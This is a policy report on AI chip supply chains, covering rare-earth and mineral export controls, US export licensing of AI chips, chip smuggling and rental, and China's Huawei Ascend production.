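The shortage reached coating makers first. In February 2026, two North American coating companies told Reuters that they had paused some production, and one was keeping its remaining yttrium for large customers such as engine makers. Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku had planned to turn Chinese yttrium into coating material for chipmaking equipment and sell it back to China, but in August its president said it had none to spare for Chinese customers. The controls are therefore also hurting China's own chip industry.

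Chip output has held up so far. In November 2026, 19 months after the controls began, the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said the shortage had not affected its production. Coated parts last for some time, and toolmakers and their suppliers hold stocks.

Chipmakers can also pay almost any price. *Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026), a fact sheet from the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), puts American consumption at about 300 tonnes a year for all purposes. At the European price, that much yttrium would cost $345 million, about half a percent of what TSMC plans to invest this year. But paying more helps only if someone outside China has yttrium to sell. The United States has no fully commercial plant for separating it, and the substitutes are generally much less effective.

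New supply is at least months away. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026. Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028, and the president of its Japanese partner, Sojitz, says supply from there will not grow before the second half of 2027. The French company Solvay will start receiving yttrium-bearing material from Brazil in 2028. If the old stocks run out first, chipmakers will compete with makers of jet engines for whatever yttrium China licenses.

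### Magnets, cerium and germanium in chip factories

Chipmaking machines use permanent magnets in the motors that position the wafer and in some of their vacuum pumps. The quantities are tiny compared with what the car industry uses. If ASML sold 60 EUV machines a year and each contained a tonne of magnets, which is probably an overestimate, the machines would need 60 tonnes, or 0.1% of China's 2024 magnet exports. The US government planned to buy up to 450 tonnes of NdFeB magnet blocks for its stockpile in fiscal 2025, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026).

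When China widened its rare-earth export controls in October 2025, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told Bloomberg that the company's long lead times meant it already had the materials it needed for "the next couple of months" (Tom's Hardware, *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*). He also said ASML had alternatives as well as inventory (Sterling and Vifflin, 2025, *ASML plays down Chinese tool stockpiling, impact of rare earth restrictions*). But he thought it was important that trade continue without such limits over the next three years.

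Two months of stock is short for a company whose machines take much longer to build. But China had a reason to keep supplying ASML, since Chinese customers accounted for 42% of its machine sales in the third quarter of 2025. That reason may be weakening, because ASML expected its Chinese sales to fall significantly in 2026.

Other toolmakers may have more trouble. According to Calcalist, a senior executive at an American semiconductor company told Bloomberg that the most immediate worry was rising magnet prices. Higher prices alone would hardly matter for machines that cost millions of dollars, but a missing magnet can delay a whole machine.

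Chinese cerium is much easier to replace. Fabs use cerium oxide to polish some layers of a wafer flat before they print the next one. China's controls do not cover cerium, and mines in California and Australia have a surplus of it.

Leading-edge logic chips also contain a little germanium, because fabs grow a mixture of silicon and germanium in some of the transistors. A layer of pure germanium 10 nanometres thick across a 300-millimetre wafer would weigh about 4 milligrams. Even if fabs wasted 99% of the germanium they bought, a million such wafers would need about 400 kilograms. The US government could sell 5,000 kilograms from its stockpile in fiscal 2025, according to USGS's *Germanium* (2026). The same fact sheet lists Belgium as the largest source of American germanium imports, with 41%, ahead of China with 23%.

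Tungsten is harder to judge. Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride gas (WF₆) to fill the tiny metal contacts in a chip. China has restricted tungsten exports since February 2025, and the price of the gas has reportedly risen more than 200% (Read, 2026, *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200%*). Planned output cuts in Japan also tightened the market for the gas, so the Chinese controls may not be the main cause of the increase.

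### The October 2025 clause on advanced chips

China's suspended October 2025 rule on foreign-made goods had a clause about chips and AI. It concerned applications to export magnets, and other listed rare-earth products, for any of these purposes:

- developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with 256 or more layers
- making the equipment or materials used to produce or test such chips
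- AI research with potential military uses

The ministry would decide these applications case by case. The first category includes practically every modern AI processor. The memory threshold seems to describe flash storage, which stacks hundreds of layers of cells, rather than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks at most 16 or so chips.

The AI category is vaguer. Under another clause of the MOFCOM notice, officials would in principle refuse items that could improve "potential military capabilities", and they could argue that a general-purpose AI model has that effect. So an AI laboratory could not have known in advance whether its supplier would face an individual review or a refusal.

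The rule's list covered rare-earth metals, magnets, parts that contain magnets, and sputtering targets, which are plates of material that a machine vaporises to deposit thin films on a wafer. Chips did not require licences. A sample declaration attached to the notice extended the rule to finished products if Chinese rare earths on the list made up more than 0.1% of their value. The list included dysprosium but not neodymium. A $200 million lithography machine would cross the threshold only if it contained more than $200,000 worth of listed rare earths, equal to about 95 kilograms of dysprosium oxide at North American prices. Few machines would contain that much, but a motor shipped to ASML could easily cross the threshold, so the rule would have slowed the supply of parts more than the sale of finished machines.

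Even a review that ended in approval could have taken about nine weeks, roughly as long as ASML's stocks would have lasted.

Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* points out that the thresholds are almost identical to those in American controls on chip exports to China. Beijing was probably signalling that it could respond with similar controls.

The rule took effect immediately, on 9 October 2025, for foreign companies that re-exported listed goods made in China, and this part lasted about four weeks. The rest of the rule never took effect. The notice is one of six that Beijing has suspended until 10 January 2027, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026).

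### The gallium, germanium and antimony ban

China has already banned exports to the United States of minerals used by the American chip industry. The ban, announced on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, covered gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamonds. China also made graphite harder to obtain.

*Gallium*, another USGS fact sheet (Schnebele, 2026), estimates that American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms, although China's export ban was in force until November. The average price rose by about 30%, to $580 a kilogram. The gallium ban should have been the most effective of these restrictions, because China makes 99% of the world's newly produced gallium and American users had only 3,400 kilograms in stock at the end of 2024, about nine weeks' worth.

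Most of this gallium must have come from China at some point. The United States had been importing gallium mainly from Canada, Japan and Germany. Of these, only Japan still produces any from ore, about 3,000 kilograms a year. Companies in these countries also refine gallium produced by others and recycle scrap. They may have sold stocks bought before the ban, but the simplest explanation for a doubling is that Chinese gallium reached the United States through other countries. In *Rocks vs. Chips*, published in February 2025, the Carnegie Endowment had already judged this likely and called the ban's first effects modest.

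The ban was hard to enforce because the volumes were small. All the gallium the United States imported in 2025 would fit in one shipping container, and it cost about $15 million. A middleman can hide that much gallium far more easily than the thousands of tonnes of magnets that carmakers need each month.

The ban caused some damage. Carnegie reported a 40% rise in the price of antimony, which is important for ammunition and night-vision equipment. American imports of gallium arsenide wafers, which go into lasers and radio chips, fell by about a quarter in 2025, though they had been falling since 2022. The doubling of gallium metal imports may partly reflect fear, because American consumption hardly changed and users' reported stocks did not grow. Traders or government agencies probably hold some of the extra gallium.

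Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 for a year and has extended the suspension from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to the American military remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Ordinary licensing, which began in 2023, also continues for buyers everywhere. This may explain why gallium still cost about 12 times as much abroad as in China in November 2026.

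### Neon and helium

Chipmakers had already survived two scares over gases that did not come from China.

Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of older lithography machines, which still print many layers of an AI chip. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two Ukrainian companies that purified roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon stopped work. Prices soared, but chipmakers used their stocks, recycled more gas and found other suppliers. Many had built up stocks after an earlier price spike, when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. No major chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of neon.

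Helium has been a harder test. Fabs use it to cool wafers and carry other gases, and it has no substitute in chipmaking. Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar, says 40 to 50% of the machines in a fab use it. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

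The war with Iran disrupted the supply of helium. In March 2026, Iranian strikes hit a Qatari gas complex that had supplied about a third of the world's helium, and the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed (CBS News, *Helium is way more important than you might think*, 2026). In July, China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its domestic users (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, 2026). By October, the spot price had tripled (Cailian Press, *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍*, 2026), and Qatar had said that full recovery would take at least three years.

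TSMC nevertheless said it did not expect a notable effect, according to *Qatar helium shutdown disrupts global semiconductor supply chains*, and its 3-nanometre lines were full in the third quarter. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore turned to the United States, whose helium exports have risen 70% since the war began. These chipmakers can outbid most other users, but Wang (2026) warns in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that they are replacing one dependence with another.

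The helium case is only partly reassuring about yttrium. When Qatar's supply stopped, two-thirds of the world's helium still came from elsewhere, but China has about 99% of the capacity to separate heavy rare earths, including yttrium. Losing Chinese yttrium would be closer to losing every helium producer at once, with buyers left with only existing stocks.

### Data centres

Data centres contain more Chinese material than chip factories do, but their operators can replace it more easily. Each hard drive has roughly 10 to 20 grams of NdFeB magnets in the motor that moves its reading arm. A hundred million drives a year would need 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes, or 2 to 3% of China's magnet exports in 2024. Operators could store more data on flash memory instead, though that would be expensive during the current memory shortage. Fans and cooling pumps can use cheaper ferrite magnets, which contain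 no rare earths, if engineers accept larger motors.

Gallium is used in some of the chips that convert electricity for servers and in lasers that send data between servers. Silicon can replace it in the power chips, but is less efficient. Some lasers can use indium phosphide instead, but China has also restricted indium since February 2025. According to *Growing export controls risk critical minerals supply chains* (Largue, 2026), the IEA ranks gallium, germanium, yttrium and the magnet rare earths among the minerals most exposed to a disruption.

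None of these shortages would shut down a data centre that is already running, but operators would have trouble expanding or replacing broken parts. A chip factory is more vulnerable to a long supply stoppage because it consumes materials every day, even though it uses less of them.

A shortage of yttrium could still slow the construction of data centres, because some of them generate their own electricity with gas turbines. The turbine blades need a heat-resistant coating made with yttrium, so turbine manufacturers would compete for it with the makers of jet engines and etching machines.

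## How do governments use chip supply to control access to AI computing power?

Governments control access to AI compute mainly by requiring licences to export advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States has the strictest rules, and it applies them to many chips made abroad because they are made with American technology. Since 2025 it has abandoned a plan to license chips worldwide, allowed some sales to China in return for payments, and extended its controls to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

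### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

To build an AI model, a company needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), who come from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that compute is the easiest of these for governments to control, for four reasons.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the size used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. This isn't possible with a published algorithm, as the American government found in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable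 because officials can count chips and look up their speed. A government can also reach nearly all of the supply through the few companies that make the chips.

AI computing can be hard to detect. A satellite image can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a model or hosting websites. A government could also hide a data centre underground or inside a factory. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so officials would struggle to find every copy in use.

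Officials can detect, withhold and count chips because chips are physical objects. The chip market is also concentrated, but that could change. If many countries made good AI chips, a buyer refused by one seller could go to another. The table shows how this would probably affect the main ways of governing compute.

| Measure | How it works | If many countries made AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | Officials refuse export licences | Buyers would go to another seller |
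| Conditions on sales | Buyers accept audits or screen their customers in return for chips | Buyers would choose a less demanding seller |
| Tracing chips | Sellers record each chip's owner in a registry | The registry would miss chips from makers that did not take part |
| Limits built into chips | A chip links to only a few others, or stops when its licence expires | Only some makers would build in the limits |
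| Reporting large clusters | Data centre owners tell their government what they have | It would still work at home |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies report who rents a lot of compute | It would still work at home, especially if a few cloud companies dominated |

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100 does at most 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so such a cluster would need about 101,000 of them, worth $3.4 billion. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, but their calculation is for GPT-4, which took a fifth as much compute. On the same assumptions, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $520 million. The order was therefore unlikely to affect universities and small companies.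 President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but Washington kept its export controls, which, unlike reporting, would not work without a concentrated chip supply.

None of these measures does much about small models, so governments worried about misuse of such models need other tools. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one processor and $200.

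### How American rules identify an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later BIS revised the rules, which now rely on a score called total processing performance:

score = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second) × (bit length)

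A data-centre chip needs a US licence for export to China if its performance score is 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations the chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. AI chips mostly do multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and the score counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Counted this way, Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992 and it needs a licence.

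The A100 can do twice as many operations a second on less precise 8-bit numbers, but its score is still 624 × 8 = 4,992. The H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the limit.

The performance score used in US export controls leaves out how fast a chip can read its memory, which often limits how quickly it can run a trained model. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a low score and fast memory. In April 2025 the US government began requiring export licences for the H20 too.

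### Chips made in other countries

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods that leave the United States would miss most of them. The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the chip counts as a product of American technology because TSMC uses American design software and machines. If the chip's performance score is too high, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it, even though the chip never enters the United States. If TSMC ignored the rule, Washington could cut off its software, machines and spare parts.

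Washington can use the same rule to restrict Korean memory. In December 2024 it put controls on high-bandwidth memory. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List, according to Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025). The list names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence.

The Netherlands and Japan control exports of chipmaking machines under their own laws. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and both countries have restricted exports of some older equipment since 2023. Burnham (2026), writing for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that ASML has serviced machines in China and that Japan's Tokyo Electron has sold key inputs to Chinese firms. Burnham wants the United States to raise the possibility of using the foreign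 direct product rule against such sales.

Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in 2025. South Korea's position is more awkward because Samsung and SK Hynix have memory factories in China. According to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, both companies now need an annual American licence to send chipmaking tools there.

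### From worldwide licensing to paid exceptions

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control access to AI chips almost everywhere. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies would have had easy access, and buyers in most other countries could have bought small amounts of compute without a licence, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models.

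Companies and allied governments protested against the diffusion rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration didn't formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime exporters had to work out which older requirements still applied. In May 2026, BIS reminded them that they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world (BIS, 2026). The administration kept one important part of the diffusion rule, which applies the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips going to any country.

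The US government meanwhile began to grant exceptions to its export controls in return for payment. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China, in return for licences. That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 there for a 25% fee, according to Pillsbury. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so it also scores 15,840, but it has more memory.

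American officials normally refused licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), they now consider applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and it may send China and Macau no more than half as many of the chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

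The rule makes it easier for Chinese companies to get chips at home than abroad. A Chinese company can get a case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, but officials will normally refuse it the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia. This makes little sense as security policy, since American inspectors could visit the Malaysian site more easily.

Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States on their way to China. In the same week, Washington introduced a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, with exemptions for chips that stay in the country. The tariff lets it collect its share at the border, and the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) advises companies to read the measures together. The legality of the payments is doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications.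 The Congressional Research Service (2026) examined the question in March.

The income from H200s may already have ended. Nvidia has stopped selling them under licence, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

### Renting chips from abroad

Chinese companies can also rent time on AI chips in data centres abroad. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap. In November 2026 the administration acted on its own with a new rule, which BIS (2026) said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

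The US Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same applies to compute for companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and for foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies.

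"Significant" means a combined score above 12,000,000, which is about 760 H100s at 15,840 each, worth $26 million. The reporting threshold in Biden's order was more than 100 times higher. At 30% of top speed, the rate Sastry and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would need about 14 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers far more than companies that train leading models, and could affect a Chinese company that only runs a chatbot for customers in South-East Asia.

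Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the rule adds up data centres that are linked and share work. The rule also applies when an operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind contestable.

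The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies with data centres in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

A government can normally require only its own cloud companies to check their customers. The US government can now impose those checks on a Malaysian data centre because the owner has few other places to buy good chips. If the owner could buy equally good Chinese chips, it could ignore the rule.

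### The chip bills in Congress

Many members of Congress think the administration is too lenient. As of 9 December 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three bills on chips, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A similar measure was dropped from last year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

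The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

The MATCH Act, a US bill, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier draft would have banned. The consultancy Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* explains that the bill relies on the foreign direct product rule, so Washington could restrict the machines even if the Dutch or Japanese government disagreed.

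The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to check whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden country. Officials could choose among methods such as inspections, statements from the owners or signals from the chips. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections need only be "periodic" under the version that a House committee passed in March, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

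A location signal would be harder to fake. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up. If he disconnected the chip, officials would know something was wrong but not where the chip was.

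The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia's behaviour supports Foster's account. A few days before the defence bill took shape, the company announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

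### What the controls are for

American officials have given several reasons for the controls, which support different policies. The original aim was to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes an effort to stop "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of applying commercial technology to military purposes. The rules therefore cover civilian companies, since a chip sold to one could be put to military use. The H200 rule aims instead to maintain American "technological superiority", a goal that allows sales as long as China stays behind.

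Sastry and colleagues focus more on safety, and suggest that governments could use compute to find out who is building powerful models, enforce safety rules, or slow development if safety research lags behind. American export controls do little of this, because they restrict who can buy chips but set no safety standards for the models buyers train.

The controls have also become a bargaining tool. The law firm Miller Chevalier notes that in 2025 and early 2026 the US government increasingly used export controls for broader foreign policy goals and less for national security. For example, as part of its 2025 truce with Beijing, it suspended a rule that extended restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on its export blacklists.

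### Objections of principle

The 25% fee is hard to reconcile with the security argument for restricting H200 sales to China. It does not reduce any danger the chips pose to the United States, and if they pose none, the government has no security reason to restrict them. The administration could reply that the risk is small but real, and that Chinese companies that buy American chips will remain dependent on them, but that would justify the sales and not the fee.

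Another objection is that the controls target countries and companies regardless of how they use the chips, so a Chinese hospital needs the same licence as a Chinese weapons laboratory. Sastry and colleagues concede that this blocks harmless research and can give the impression that Washington is targeting people for their background. They suggest limits built into the chips as a more precise alternative, such as a cap on how many can work together, but call the technology unproven. A remote off switch would also be a target for hackers, and buyers might reasonably refuse a chip that a foreign government could turn off.

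Tracking and reporting also create a privacy problem. A registry of chips and their users would contain commercial secrets, and a government could misuse it. China's ministry similarly learns about foreign manufacturers from their applications for magnet licences. Sastry and colleagues would therefore leave out consumer devices and small amounts of compute.

Other countries object to obeying American law on goods that never enter the United States. The legal basis for the foreign direct product rule weakens as the rule is extended, but companies rarely challenge it in court because they expect to lose. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's response to the three bills in July. China weakened its own case by writing a similar rule for rare earths in October 2025, but the United States can hardly deny China's right to control a German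 motor containing Chinese dysprosium while American rules control Taiwanese chips made with American software.

Control over compute could also let a handful of governments decide which countries develop advanced AI, with little say for poorer countries. Sastry and colleagues propose reserving some computing capacity for poorer countries at subsidised prices. The November rule instead makes it harder for Indonesia and Brazil to buy chips, and makes it easier for American companies than for local ones to build data centres there.

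## Do chip export controls weaken over time?

Negotiators have weakened American chip controls faster than smugglers or Chinese engineers have. Washington lifted or suspended two of the controls after less than four months, at least partly to secure Chinese rare earths. Chinese companies have gained a lot of compute through smuggling and foreign data centres, but they still have far less than American companies. China probably cannot make a competitive substitute for Nvidia's chips before 2030.

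### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year.

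Newer evidence points to more smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100.) The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI's model allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

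The largest prosecution concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department accuses them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, although it explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. Bloomberg has reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may be outside China.

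Public allegations of smuggling add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI says is about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic supply at around 1.2 million, so the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents increased China's compute by about half. Epoch AI puts the smuggled chips at 3% of the world's compute, so China would have had 8 or 9% with them and 5 or 6% without them.

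Stricter rules can increase smuggling. After the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, smuggling of better chips grew. Smuggling is lucrative because buyers pay up to twice the manufacturer's price. CNAS estimates that smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million, while BIS, the licensing agency, had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

### Rented chips

These estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting was generally legal until BIS's rule on foreign data centres took effect in November 2026.

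Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, appears to have used several sources of chips. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company in July of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg reported in November on documents that show Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. With the usual eight chips each, the servers would provide about 640 H100-equivalents, far too few to train a leading model. Also in November, the company was seeking Nvidia chips in European data centres, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European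 neoclouds* (Hess, 2026).

Renting compute seems to matter more to Moonshot than those 32 servers. Moonshot expects that losing all its foreign compute would lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. These sources are anonymous, and a company that wants a rule relaxed has a reason to exaggerate its effects.

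The Business Times also reports that Asian data-centre operators are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though a fall this small could have other causes.

### Huawei's output

China's main substitute for Nvidia's chips is the Ascend series, which Huawei designs and the Chinese foundry SMIC increasingly fabricates. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. But Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has only about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s in computing power, and Nvidia's equals 23 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates the gap at roughly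 25 times.

Huawei can't meet demand in China, so it has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

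The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for its 2026 chips.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

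About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stock in 2026, so the restriction is only now starting to have its full effect, two years late.

If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is forecast to expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But Epoch AI calculates that even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, it would make only 11% as much compute as Nvidia that year.

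### Yields and lithography

SMIC has no EUV lithography machines, so it prints fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects no Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

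Large chips are also harder to make without defects. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of chips that work (the yield) drops quickly as the chips get bigger:

yield of large chip = (yield of small chip)^(large area / small area)

Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. The yield for an AI chip of 800 square millimetres would then be 0.7^(800/137), or about 12%. Huawei has responded by making smaller pieces of silicon and joining them. The Ascend 910C has two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. By the same formula, the smaller pieces in the 950 raise the yield of each piece from about 18% to 35%, but they leave less room for computing circuits.

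Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei says its first folded phone chip is 54% denser than its predecessor. American controls do not cover many of the machines needed for stacking, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch supplier of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But stacking large AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips. Huawei does not plan to fold an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips.

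Nvidia's lead per chip is growing. Its B300 is about 7 times as fast on paper as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times next year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that China's hardware was catching up on paper.

China has done better with less advanced products. According to The Wire China, sanctions and export controls failed to stop the rise of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a flash-memory maker that is heading for a record stock-market listing.

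### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese companies can run finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips much more easily than they can train new ones. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 for which the hardware was known, and only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips.

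Chinese developers are now reportedly training large AI models on Chinese chips. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team led by Huawei had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and it usually needs less compute than the first stage. The delivery company Meituan went further and said it had trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

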